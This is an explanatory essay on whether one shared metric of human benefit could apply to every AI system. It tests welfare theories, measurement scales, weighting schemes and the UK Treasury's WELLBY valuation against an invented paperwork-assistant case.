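# Measuring human benefit with one metric for every AI

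## What the criterion says and what a shared metric must do

People who build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems often justify them by their benefit to humans. That benefit can be anything from a cured infection to a free hour on a Sunday, and most people who cite it attach no number to it. The question here is whether they could. A metric is a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes so that people can compare them. If every AI system applied the same metric for human benefit, a tutor, a medical scheduler and a chatbot would all be held to the same standard. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long worked on part of this problem under the name of welfare, or well-being, which means how well a person's life goes for that person. AI makes the problem more pressing because one product can slightly affect a million lives, and the system itself may have to judge which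 of two actions does people more good.

One candidate for the single standard defines benefit to humans as "what has changed for humans, no matter how small". The wording has no known author and comes with no rules for its use. It covers results, not the developer's intentions, and sets no minimum size for a change. It also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so losing a friendship counts as a change just as gaining one does.

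An invented case will help to test it. A company offers an AI assistant that fills in forms, drafts letters to public offices and checks bills, and 1,000,000 people use it. Ana saves 20 minutes a week, or just over 17 hours a year. Ben talks to the assistant in the evenings and feels less lonely, but sees his friends less. Chen gets a $300 refund he would have missed. The developer claims that the assistant raises users' life satisfaction by an average of 0.01 points on a survey scale from 0 to 10. Every user could have gained 0.01 points, or one user in a hundred could have gained a whole point and the others nothing. Either way, the claimed total is 10,000 points, or 10,000 WELLBYs if the gain lasts a year (one WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year).

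### Three readings of the criterion

Taken literally, the phrase requires a list of every difference in people's lives. Ana's entry would include the 20 minutes and whatever she did with them. Such a list would be enormous and, more importantly, would provide no way to rank outcomes. If one version of the assistant saves Ana her 20 minutes and another finds Chen his $300, the lists would not show which version did more good. They would not even mark differences as good or bad, so Ben's missed evenings with friends and his reduced loneliness would both appear simply as differences.

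A second reading treats the phrase as a yes-or-no test of whether anyone is better off, even slightly. This test ranks an action that helps somebody above one that helps nobody, but with a million users, practically every action helps somebody. A version that found Chen's refund but wasted an hour of every other user's time would pass, and the test would rank it equal to a version that found the refund without harming anyone.

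On the remaining reading, benefit is a net amount: add up the gains, subtract the losses, and let no change drop out for being small. Write *w* for a person's welfare after the AI system has acted, and *b* for the same person's welfare in the baseline, the state with which one compares the outcome. For *n* people the score of an action is

V = (w₁ − b₁) + (w₂ − b₂) + … + (wₙ − bₙ)

Any two actions with such a score can be ranked by comparing their numbers. Suppose version A of the assistant raises each of its 1,000,000 users by 0.01 points, while version B raises 10,000 users by 0.5 points and lowers the other 990,000 by 0.001.

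| Reading | Version A | Version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of differences | 1,000,000 small gains | 10,000 larger gains, 990,000 tiny losses | No answer |
| Is anyone better off? | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Net amount, no cut-off | +10,000 | +4,010 | A |
| Net amount, ignoring changes below 0.05 | 0 | +5,000 | B |

The bottom row shows that the ranking here depends on the clause "no matter how small". A cut-off at 0.05 points excludes everything version A achieved and all the harm version B did, which reverses their order.

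Only the net amount, then, can rank two actions of an AI system in general, but it also requires the most information. The formula needs a welfare number for each person, in a unit that means the same for everyone, and it needs a baseline. The wording of the criterion supplies neither. A plain sum is the simplest way to combine a million people's changes into one figure, but there are others.

### What kind of number the score must be

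People have long disagreed about whether inner states can be measured. In 1932 the British Association appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be, and after seven years its members still disagreed. One member argued that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone defined what it means to add sensations. The psychologist Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that measurement, broadly defined, is just assigning numerals according to rules, and that the useful question is which relations among the numerals carry information.

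His answer was a set of scale types. Numbers on football shirts form a nominal scale, which only tells players apart. An ordinal scale puts things in order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, equal steps on it do not represent equal differences in hardness. Equal steps do represent equal differences on an interval scale such as Celsius, but its zero is a convention, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. Kilograms and metres belong to ratio scales, which have a true zero, so one amount can be twice another.

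Adding up changes in welfare requires at least an interval scale, because on an ordinal scale an arbitrary choice of numbers can turn a net benefit into a net harm. Suppose one user rises from 2 to 4 on a welfare scale while another falls from 9 to 8. The net change is +1. If the scale is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters, so squaring them all loses no information. The first user now rises from 4 to 16 and the second falls from 81 to 64, so the net change is −5.

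A metric of change does not need a true zero of welfare, a point at which a life contains no good or bad at all, because "no change" serves as its zero. Dates work the same way. The year 2000 is not "twice" the year 1000 in any useful sense, because people chose where calendars start, but 20 years is exactly twice 10 years, because subtracting one date from another cancels out the arbitrary starting point.

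Survey answers may not reach the interval level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of people rating their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, where there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Stevens thought most scales psychologists used were ordinal. He tolerated averaging on them because the results were often fruitful, but he added that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Even a small error of this kind could undermine a developer's claim of an average gain of 0.01.

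### Validity and reliability

A score can use the right kind of scale and still be a bad measure. A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture, and reliable if repeated or independent measurements give the same result. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high every morning is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of body weight. One whose readings vary by two kilograms from one weighing to the next is unreliable, even if they are right on average.

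When a criterion is about change, an error matters only if it differs between readings. A scale that always adds three kilograms still gives the right figure for weight lost over a month, because the error is in both readings. But if Chen is so pleased with his refund that he answers every survey question more generously that week, his score rises by more than his life has improved.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a synthesis of work on the systems that choose what people see in feeds and online shops, breaks validity and reliability into parts. Following Jacobs and Wallach, it separates face validity (is the measure plausible?) from content validity (does it cover all the relevant parts of the concept?), convergent validity (does it agree with other accepted measures?) and discriminant validity (does it pick up something the other measures do not?). Minutes saved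 would be a passable measure for Ana, but it lacks content validity for Ben because it leaves out his loneliness and his friends. Reliability is judged by agreement between repeated tests, between different judges, and between different ways of asking the same question.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* also notes that most metrics are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what one cares about. Its example is dwell time, the time a user spends on a page, which designers have used as a sign of satisfaction. If older people read more slowly, dwell time overstates how satisfied they are. Similarly, a developer who measured the paperwork assistant's benefit in minutes of use would find that the people who struggle most with forms benefit most, because they take longer to complete them.

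### Four things "shared" can mean

Two AI systems from different firms might both have to score the paperwork assistant. They share a definition if both take benefit to mean the net change in users' life satisfaction. They share data if both use the same survey answers and usage records. They share a procedure if both turn data into a score by the same steps, with the same baseline, follow-up period and treatment of users who gave up after a week. They share scores if both arrive at 0.01.

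Two systems can use the same definition of benefit and still report different numbers if one compares users with their own answers from last month and the other compares them with similar people who never used the assistant. Matching numbers also prove little, because both systems might have copied the figure from the developer's brochure.

Two developers can both promise beneficial AI and mean different things by it, so using the same word does not give them a shared metric. Yudkowsky's *'Beneficial'*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum (a site for research on making AI systems act as people intend), treats "beneficial" as a variable that stands for whatever the speaker means by "really actually good".

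A metric common to all AI systems must have the same definition and procedure everywhere, but the data will differ because different systems act on different people. Two systems' scores need to agree, within a stated margin, only when they judge the same case on the same evidence.

### Who has asked for such a measure

People have called for a human measure of AI for several years, though their proposals differ from the criterion and from each other. The most recent proposal, in Wood's *The Universal Benefit Ethic (UBE)* (2026), is a yes-or-no test. A committee of at least five people with no material ties to the provider would vote on each AI system that counts as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. The provider could release the system only if a majority found that it is of net benefit to every group of stakeholders it materially affects. The committee would vote again after major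 upgrades and otherwise every year.

This is much stricter than asking whether anyone is better off, and perhaps too strict. Wood includes competitors among the groups a provider has some relation to. An assistant good enough to take customers from a rival leaves competitors worse off, so under a literal reading it would fail however much Ana and Chen gained. The vote also cannot rank two systems that both pass.

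Wood claims that another committee could reliably replicate the result, but he reports no test of this, and reliability seems to depend on the case. If each of five members votes independently and has a 90% chance of voting YES, two such committees agree about 98% of the time. For a borderline system, where the chance is 60%, they agree about 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

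Jonathan Stray (2020) argued in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a Partnership on AI post, that almost every AI algorithm is built to increase some number, and that a number such as user engagement can reward clickbait and outrage. He proposed that product teams start from established well-being surveys, whose core question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" His main example is Facebook, which in late 2017 began to favour posts that it predicted would lead to "meaningful social interactions". Facebook built this proxy for well-being from user surveys. It estimated that related changes to its video product cut time on the site by 50 million hours a day. Changing a metric can therefore change behaviour on a vast scale, but Facebook published nothing on whether anyone's well-being improved.

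Stray wanted the people affected to have a say in choosing metrics, and he expected metrics to need replacing as conditions change. He did not ask for one metric for everything. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) later went further in *What are you optimizing for?*, denying that any single definition of value fits all recommender systems, partly because people disagree politically and partly because value depends on context. They also thought that many values are widely shared and that useful instruments for measuring human outcomes exist. A defender of the common metric has to show that enough values are shared to support it.

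The nearest thing to an official measure comes from IEEE, an engineering body that issues technical standards. IEEE complained that society judges AI largely by how much it adds to economic production. To remedy this, in May 2020 it published IEEE 7010-2020, a "recommended practice" for assessing the impact of AI on human well-being (IEEE, 2020). A recommended practice ranks above a guide and below a full standard, and following it is voluntary. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who sat on the working group, describe the process in *IEEE 7010*. An organisation first asks users and other affected people what the system does to them. It then picks indicators from twelve domains, among them health, work, community, environment and satisfaction with life. It collects data from people before and after they use the system, and from similar people who do not use it, and repeats the cycle as it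 learns. Schiff and colleagues concede that it is hard to attribute a change in well-being to one product, and when they wrote, nobody had published a case of the practice in use.

Organisations that follow IEEE 7010 mostly share a procedure. Each one chooses its own indicators and may adapt them, so two firms can both follow the practice and produce figures that can't be compared. The breadth of the practice does help in a case like Ben's. According to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), an assessment of a chatbot can be expected to flag social relationships and psychological health as separate areas of concern, so both of his changes would show up. But the practice, as Schiff and colleagues describe it, has no step that combines the indicators into one number. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* likewise reports helpful and harmful behaviour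 separately for ImpactBench, a set of well-being tests for AI models. Ben's dashboard would show a fall in loneliness and a fall in time with friends on separate lines, with no rule for weighing one against the other.

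## Deciding what counts as a benefit, and whether the kinds add up

Weighing Ben's loneliness against his friendships requires a view of why each matters to how well his life goes. Philosophers mostly sort such views into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain count. Desire theorists look at whether people get what they want. Objective list theorists name several goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that make a life better even for someone who takes no pleasure in them. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed looking instead at what a person is really able to do and be. Anyone designing a metric needs to choose one of these answers, or a defensible mixture, before scoring Ana, Ben or Chen.

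### Pleasure and pain

Hedonism rests on the plausible thought that something can benefit a person only by making her experience better. Jeremy Bentham turned this into something close to a metric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that he valued an experience by its duration and intensity. Suppose Ana's feelings stand at −2 on a scale from −10 to 10 while she fills in forms, and at +1 when she does something else. Spending 17 fewer hours a year on forms gains her 17 × 3 = 51 point-hours. If the assistant makes 200 hours of Ben's lonely evenings one point better, but 30 hours that he used to spend with friends at +5 now pass at +1, he gains 200 point-hours and loses 120. A hedonist would record a benefit of 80, and would not count Chen's $300 until it changes how he feels.

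In sums like these, enough of a small benefit can outweigh almost anything. In one thought experiment, a soul chooses between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels a faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If the human life yields 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's life a tenth of a unit, the oyster's total is higher after more than 800,000 years. Some people accept that result, but many say they would prefer the human life to an oyster life of any length. John Stuart Mill held that pleasures also differ in quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare outweighs any amount of basic animal pleasure. This supports choosing the human life, but it means the two kinds of pleasure can't be added into one total, because no finite exchange rate connects them.

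Robert Nozick raised a more fundamental objection. He imagined a machine that you could plug into for the rest of your life. It would give you whatever experiences you most value, such as writing a great novel, and you would not know you were on it. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake because people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. Ben's case is milder because he knows he is talking to software. But if he feels as close to the assistant as he once felt to his friends, a hedonist has no reason to care about the difference between them.

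Hedonists can answer that the intuition against Nozick's experience machine helps people enjoy life. People who value novels and friends for their own sake tend to enjoy life more than people who chase enjoyment, so the intuition could be widespread even if hedonism were true. Roger Crisp, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, considers it unsound to dismiss hedonism after only a brief look at Nozick's example.

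### Getting what one wants

Welfare economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences largely because feelings are hidden and hard to compare, whereas they could infer preferences from observable choices and then rank them. Desire theories also handle the experience machine well, because a person who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating one. They also imply that the refund benefits Chen even if it lands in an account he never checks, because he wants the money he is owed.

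Counting satisfied desires can overstate the benefit of products that create the desires they satisfy. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for it every morning, and severe suffering in any user who goes without. Someone who takes it up satisfies 365 extra desires a year, so by a simple count the addiction is an improvement. An assistant that left a user wanting a chat every evening, and then provided it, would also score well. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) gives more ordinary examples: users may prefer flattery to truth, or a rapid answer to real understanding.

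Desire theorists can respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. Ben may want to keep his friends more than he wants any particular chat. But people can only want what they know about. Crisp gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. When someone offers him work outside as a cook or a gardener, he stays because he has no conception of those lives. Informed-desire theories are therefore based on what a person would want if he knew all the relevant facts. For Ben, those facts include what his friends think of his absence.

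This repair has limits that matter for software. On Crisp's account, the person must actually have the desire. Suppose Ben would want to join a choir only after learning more about choirs. If an AI system predicted this and signed him up today, it would satisfy no desire of his and could not yet count the result as a benefit. Full information also doesn't guarantee sensible desires. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her. Those who disagree may share Aristotle's view that people want things because they think them good, which suggests that wanting things isn't what makes them good.

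### Lists of goods, and freedoms

Objective list theorists draw that conclusion. If friendship is good for Ben, it is good whether or not he wants it. Their lists have to be complete, so a list is wrong if it omits anything that makes people better off. They disagree about what unites the entries. Perfectionists think that each one develops human nature, while others claim only that each makes a life better in its own way. Critics complain that the entries come from intuition, but Crisp replies that hedonists and desire theorists also have only intuition to rely on.

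A more common complaint is that lists are elitist, because they credit people with benefits they neither enjoy nor want. A hybrid theory avoids this by counting friendship as a benefit only when the person enjoys or wants it. This seems less fair when a product changes what the person wants. Suppose that after a year with the assistant, Ben no longer cares about his friends. On the hybrid theory, he now loses nothing by not seeing them, so the metric records less harm the more the assistant has changed him.

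Sen illustrated his approach by comparing a person who fasts with a person who starves. Neither eats, but the one who fasts could. He used "functioning" for what a person actually does or is, and "capability" for the real opportunity to achieve it. One reason to measure capabilities is that people in bad circumstances often learn to want little and be content with it, so measuring their satisfaction would miss what they lack. On this approach, Ana's 20 minutes and Chen's $300 enlarge their options, whatever they do with the time or money. For Ben, much depends on whether his friends would still welcome him. If they would, he has kept the capability and just isn't using it.

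Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, while Sen declined to fix a list and left the choice to public discussion. Both approaches require someone to decide which freedoms matter. Freedoms are also hard to count. One attempt is human power, which measures in bits how many goals a person could attain and how reliably.

### Where the verdicts part

A few more details about the three users make the disagreement clearer. Ana spends her free minutes scrolling on her phone and feels no better than she did filling in her forms. Ben enjoys his evenings more than before, as in the hedonist's sum. He still wants to keep his friends but doesn't know they are giving up on him. If he knew, he would cut down on the chats. Chen's refund sits in a savings account he never opens.

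| View | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No change | Gain | No change |
| Actual desires, counted one by one | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Informed desires | Gain | Loss | Gain |
| Objective list of friendship, knowledge and achievement | No change | Loss | No change |
| Capabilities | Gain | Loss | Gain |

The details are invented, but the disagreement would be large in practice. If 900,000 of the assistant's million users resembled Ana, a capability theorist would credit it with freeing more than 15 million hours of their time a year, while a hedonist would credit it with no benefit to them.

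Kahneman and Deaton found that different aspects of people's experience correlate differently with income, so Chen's $300 would be worth more on one scale than on another. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova cites this finding in *Can the science of well-being be value free?* to answer the argument that the choice of scale hardly matters because happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of flourishing usually rise and fall together. Even a strong correlation across a population would not make the metric reliable in Ben's case, because the assistant may improve his mood by replacing the friendships that normally go with a good mood.

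### One thing or several

No theory has won, perhaps because "well-being" doesn't name one thing. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?* Alexandrova observes that a development economist, a doctor and a good friend consider different goods and set different thresholds when they judge how someone is doing. She explains this with what she calls contextualism, the view that the meaning of "doing well" changes with the setting. She favours what she calls mid-level theories. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, these describe well-being for a particular kind of person in particular circumstances, such as toddlers.

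Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being* quotes her as asking that a definition be "fit for purpose". A tutor, a medical scheduler and a chatbot have different purposes, so if she is right, using a single criterion for all three is a mistake.

Shifting thresholds don't harm a metric of change. A temperature of 60 degrees is cool for an oven but dangerous for a bath, yet one thermometer can measure both, and a rise of five degrees is the same in each. Similarly, a doctor and a friend could disagree about whether Ben is doing well and still agree on how much he has changed. Alexandrova's claim that the goods themselves vary is the problem for such a metric. If the doctor looks only at symptoms of depression and the friend looks at Ben's social life, one can report a gain where the other reports a loss.

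*Is There a Single Concept of Well-Being?* discusses a rival account, "differential realisation", on which "well-being" keeps one meaning but different things realise it in different settings. The doctor and the friend then use different measures of the same thing. In *Against Contextualism about Prudential Discourse*, Guy Fletcher rejects Alexandrova's case for shifting meanings. Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, also argues against her pluralism and builds a single framework on capabilities.

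Ordinary conversation gives the critics some support. If the friend told the doctor, "He isn't doing well. He has lost everyone he knew," the doctor could hardly reply that they were discussing different subjects, and would more naturally admit that she had looked at only part of Ben's life. Some changes, such as developing constant severe pain, also make a life worse by all their standards.

A single concept of benefit would still not give a single number, because someone has to decide how much mood and friendship each contribute. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by people with a background in AI, proposes working without an agreed theory and using imperfect measures such as PERMA. This is the psychologist Martin Seligman's set of five ingredients: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. The proposal is a sensible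 way to start, but it doesn't avoid the philosophy, because the essay also requires benefit to "ground out in the lived experience of humans", which rules out Chen's unnoticed refund and invites Nozick's objection. A developer who wants one figure would still have to combine PERMA's five ingredients.

### Weighing Ben's two changes

The usual way to combine kinds of benefit is a weighted sum. Suppose Ben's loneliness improves by 2 points and his contact with friends worsens by 1, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Give loneliness a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and contact the remaining 1 − *w*. His total change is

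2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

which is positive only if *w* is more than a third. With equal weights Ben gains 0.5. If contact with friends carries three-quarters of the weight, he loses 0.25. Better surveys can't settle which weight is right, because both totals use the same data.

The effect of a weight also depends on the scale it multiplies. If the developer records contact from 0 to 100 and leaves the loneliness scale unchanged, Ben's loss becomes 10 points, and the total is positive only if loneliness gets more than five-sixths of the weight. Equal weights therefore favour whichever kind of benefit has the scale with the larger numbers. Standardising the scales is another choice that somebody has to defend.

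Alexandrova sets out an objection to all such sums in *Is Well-being a Number?*. The objection is that well-being is like a stew, in which more of an ingredient isn't always better because the whole combination has to work. An hour with friends may mean much more to someone who has one such hour a month than to someone who has thirty, but a weighted sum gives every extra hour the same value.

The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, is one formula that does respond to the mixture. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) report in *Optimising for Flourishing* that the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores AI models' answers on seven dimensions of a good life, uses a geometric mean so that a high score on one dimension cannot hide a low score on another.

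If Ben's loneliness score goes from 4 to 6, where higher means less lonely, and his contact score falls from 6 to 5, the geometric mean of the two rises from about 4.9 to 5.5. For a user who has hardly any friends and makes the same gain on loneliness, but whose contact score falls from 2 to 1, the mean drops from about 2.8 to 2.4. Under this formula, losing a friend counts as worse for the person with fewer friends, which seems right.

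Unlike a plain sum of changes, though, the score needs a true zero. Adding 10 to all four of the second user's readings loses no information on an interval scale, but it turns her loss into a gain, with her score now rising from about 13.0 to 13.3.

T. M. Scanlon doubts that any theory will explain how to compare goods such as personal relations and success in one's aims, since so much depends on context. Crisp answers that people compare them all the time, for example when someone offers them a highly paid job many miles from their friends and family. That is true, but being able to decide whether to take the job doesn't show that salary and friendship can be measured on one scale.

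### Lives that no number ranks

Another argument aims to prove that some pairs of lives have no common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents Joseph Raz's version, which compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Ben's choice has the same structure. In one life he sees his friends often and spends lonely evenings in between. In the other he has the assistant, rarely feels lonely and seldom sees anyone. A third life is the same as the second, except that the subscription costs $5 less a year. The argument runs as follows.

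1. Neither the life with friends nor the life with the assistant is better for Ben than the other.
2. The life with the cheaper assistant is better than the life with the assistant at its old price.
3. The life with the cheaper assistant is still not better than the life with friends.
4. Therefore the life with friends and the life with the assistant are not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other, and $5 would settle the matter.

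Philosophers call two lives incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. No pair of numbers can represent how such lives compare, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out that this holds even for a scale that only ranks lives.

A defender of the metric can deny the opening step and say that one life really is better, though nobody knows which. More facts about Ben might then settle the question. But suppose he has lived each life for a year, remembers both well, and still finds that $5 makes no difference. The defender then has to say that Ben still doesn't know how good the two lives are, even though he knows everything else about them. That is possible, but neither Ben nor an AI system could find the number, so nobody could use it even if it existed.

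John Broome explains cases like Ben's by vagueness. If a man is borderline bald, counting his hairs won't settle whether he is bald, and "better" may have borderline cases too. If Ben's choice is one of them, it would be neither true nor false that the life with friends is better. The small-improvement argument doesn't exclude this possibility, as *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues. Broome also makes the bolder claim that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His proof depends on what he calls the collapsing principle, and several philosophers have produced counterexamples to it. The modest claim that Ben's choice might be a borderline case doesn't depend on that principle.

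Ruth Chang accepts all the steps but denies the conclusion that the two lives can't be compared. She thinks things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal.

Chang then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, which starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. One small step along the line surely can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Some critics reject this argument, which resembles the reasoning that removing one grain from a heap never stops it being a heap. If Chang is right, Ben can choose rationally between his two lives, but no pair of numbers captures how they compare.

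A metric that credits Ben with exactly +0.5 is hard to defend on each of these accounts. If the problem is ignorance, nobody can know that the figure is right. If it is vagueness, other figures are equally acceptable. If the lives are on a par, any exact figure misdescribes them.

### Ranking only where the weights agree

Sen gives up the single weight but keeps as much of the ranking as possible. He first worked out the idea for comparisons between people, where one person's gain may have no exact size relative to another's. Applied to kinds of benefit, it starts from a range of admissible weights, which are all those a reasonable person could defend. One outcome ranks above another only if it does at least as well under every admissible weight and better under some. If it does better under some weights and worse under others, the pair stays unranked, so the result is a partial ordering.

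Suppose people agree that loneliness deserves between a quarter and a half of the weight, and the developer is considering several designs for Ben.

| Design | Loneliness | Contact with friends | Total if loneliness has ¼ | Total if loneliness has ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Current assistant | +2 | −1 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Warmer assistant | +4 | −1 | +0.25 | +1.5 |
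| Assistant that prompts Ben to ring friends | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The totals change linearly with the weight, so checking both ends of the range is enough. The warmer assistant and the prompting assistant each have higher totals than the current assistant and than no assistant. The other two of the six pairs, the current assistant against no assistant and the warmer assistant against the prompting one, stay unranked.

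This also follows the pattern of the small-improvement argument. If the current assistant improved Ben's loneliness by 2.3 points instead of 2, its total would range from about −0.18 to +0.65, so it would still not rank above having no assistant. The disagreement ends only if the improvement is 3 points or more.

People can still choose when two options are unranked. Sen distinguished optimising, which requires an option at least as good as all the others, from maximising, which requires only that no other option is better. A developer who maximises can discard the current assistant and release either of the two better designs.

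However, maximising can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the developer releases the prompting assistant and replaces it a year later with the warmer one, which is permissible because the pair is unranked. The year after, the developer switches to a weaker prompting assistant that gains Ben 0.9 on each scale. That is permissible too, because its total of 0.9 lies between the warmer assistant's +0.25 and +1.5. Two permitted updates have now reduced Ben's total from 1 to 0.9. The developer can prevent this by comparing each new version with every earlier one, not just the one it replaces.

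Chance raises a further problem. Caspar Hare asked how to choose between two actions when, whatever happens, their results can't be ranked against each other. Suppose Ben can choose between two options that depend on the same coin toss. Under the first, heads gives him a slightly improved prompting assistant and tails a slightly improved warmer one. Under the second, heads gives him the original warmer assistant and tails the original prompting one. Whichever way the coin lands, some admissible weights favor the first option and others the second. But before the toss, the first has the higher average benefit on every admissible weight, and Hare argues for choosing it. A metric that applied Sen's rule to averages would also rank the first option higher, while one that applied the rule to each result separately would leave the two unranked.

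How many pairs the rule leaves unranked depends mostly on the range of weights allowed. If any weight from 0 to 1 is allowed, one design outranks another only when it is at least as good on both scales, which leaves four of the six pairs in the table unranked. Adding dimensions leaves even more pairs unranked. With six dimensions and no limits on the weights, only one pair in 32 can be ranked if the differences on each dimension are independent and equally likely to go either way. So the rule is useful only if people can agree to exclude some weights.

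### Where the 2026 proposals get their weights

Ruan and colleagues, two researchers at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and one at the advisory firm WTW, propose that human flourishing should be a main test of whether AI succeeds. They score it on six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They start from an existing survey framework with six domains, including happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships. International studies found that people in nearly every culture studied value these, which is a fair reason to include most of the framework's domains. The case for the planetary dimension rests instead on the dependence of human lives on ecological systems.

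That dependence can make a metric of human benefit count the same benefit twice. If cleaner air improves someone's health by one point and planetary well-being by one point, a metric that weights each dimension at one-sixth adds two-sixths of a point, although the person has benefited only through her health. Financial well-being has the same problem. Ruan and colleagues report that the survey framework includes financial security as a means to the other domains, so Chen's $300 would count once as money and again as whatever good it did him. They acknowledge that the dimensions overlap but offer no correction.

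The weights in their formula add up to 1 and represent society's preferences. Ruan and colleagues give no values for them, concede that they are "not empirically calibrated", and want the people affected to help set them. Even agreed weights would not settle Ben's case, because loneliness and the frequency of human contact are both indicators of relational well-being. His gain and his loss therefore fall within one dimension, and the formula has no rule for combining them.

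Their safeguards are more convincing than their method of adding the benefits together. They would approve an AI system only if flourishing rises overall compared with what would have happened otherwise, no important dimension falls below an agreed floor, no group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds under different weights, and no feasible alternative does better. In their invented example, a firm introduces AI across 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but the workers lose autonomy, security and meaning, so the firm would have to redesign the system before expanding it.

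The test of alternative weights is close to Sen's rule, and Ben's current assistant would fail it if the weights ranged from a quarter to a half. But Ruan and colleagues don't say which alternatives count, so a developer can pass by picking a narrow enough range.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, go further and choose no theory at all. They use "positive alignment" to mean building AI systems that support flourishing as well as avoiding harm. They sort theories of the good life into hedonic, desire-based, objective list and perfectionist families, and expect the elements to reinforce one another because virtues help people reach meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. They also acknowledge that the dimensions of flourishing don't reliably move together and trade off differently across cultures and stages of life, as they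 do for Ben, so the weights given to each dimension still matter.

They therefore propose no weights, and they warn that training a system towards a single proxy, such as happiness or productivity, could distort the lives it is meant to improve. They want users and communities to decide what counts as flourishing. This respects people's differences and still leaves some room for a common metric, because every AI system could follow the same procedure and treat each person's own weights as data. Ben's two changes would then score +0.8 for a user who gives loneliness a weight of 0.6, and −0.4 for a user who gives it 0.2.

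Personal weights also have a weakness, because a product can change them. If Ben gives loneliness a weight of 0.3 when he starts using the assistant, his two changes add up to a loss of 0.1. If a year of evening chats moves that weight to 0.6, the same two changes become a gain of 0.8, although he is no less lonely and has no more friends. Fixing his weights at the start would prevent this but also ignore any good reasons he had for changing his mind.

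## Choosing a unit

Ben's 0.8 is measured in points on two scales that the developer picked. The makers of a tutor or a medical scheduler will have picked different ones, so nobody can compare their totals with his. A shared metric needs a unit that all of them can use. Governments already use three: the WELLBY for satisfaction with life, the QALY (quality-adjusted life year) for health, and money. Two researchers have recently proposed a fourth, human power, which reflects what people could achieve if they tried.

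### Points of life satisfaction

The developer's gain of 0.01 points per user across 1,000,000 users equals 10,000 WELLBYs if it lasts a year, but only 5,000 if it lasts six months.

The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance* (2021) values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At that price, the benefit the developer claims is worth £130 million, or £130 per user. This was still the official figure in mid-2026. *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's main guide to judging public spending, refers readers to the wellbeing guidance for the value. The Chancellor announced no new figure when an MP asked her in June whether she planned to update that guidance (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

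Analysts have to adjust the £13,000 for inflation and growth themselves. They multiply it by the ratio of current prices to 2019 prices, and then by the ratio of current to 2019 real output per person, raised to the power 1.3. If prices had risen by 25% and real output per person by 2%, a WELLBY would now be worth £13,000 × 1.25 × 1.02^1.3, or about £16,700.

The £13,000 is the midpoint between two estimates. The lower one starts from £70,158, the government's value in 2019 prices for a year in full health. The guidance assumes that healthy people rate their lives at about 8 and that a life no better than death would score 1, so it divides by 7 and gets £10,023. The higher estimate uses a study in which life satisfaction rises by 1.96 points on the 0 to 10 scale when the natural logarithm of a person's income rises by 1. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, a point is therefore worth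 £30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649.

Even the 1.96 depends on a judgement call. The study used a scale from 1 to 7 and found an effect of 1.25, which the Treasury multiplied by 11/7 because the new scale has eleven answers and the study's had seven. Matching the ends of the two scales would instead mean multiplying by 10/6, which would lower the price of a point to about £14,700.

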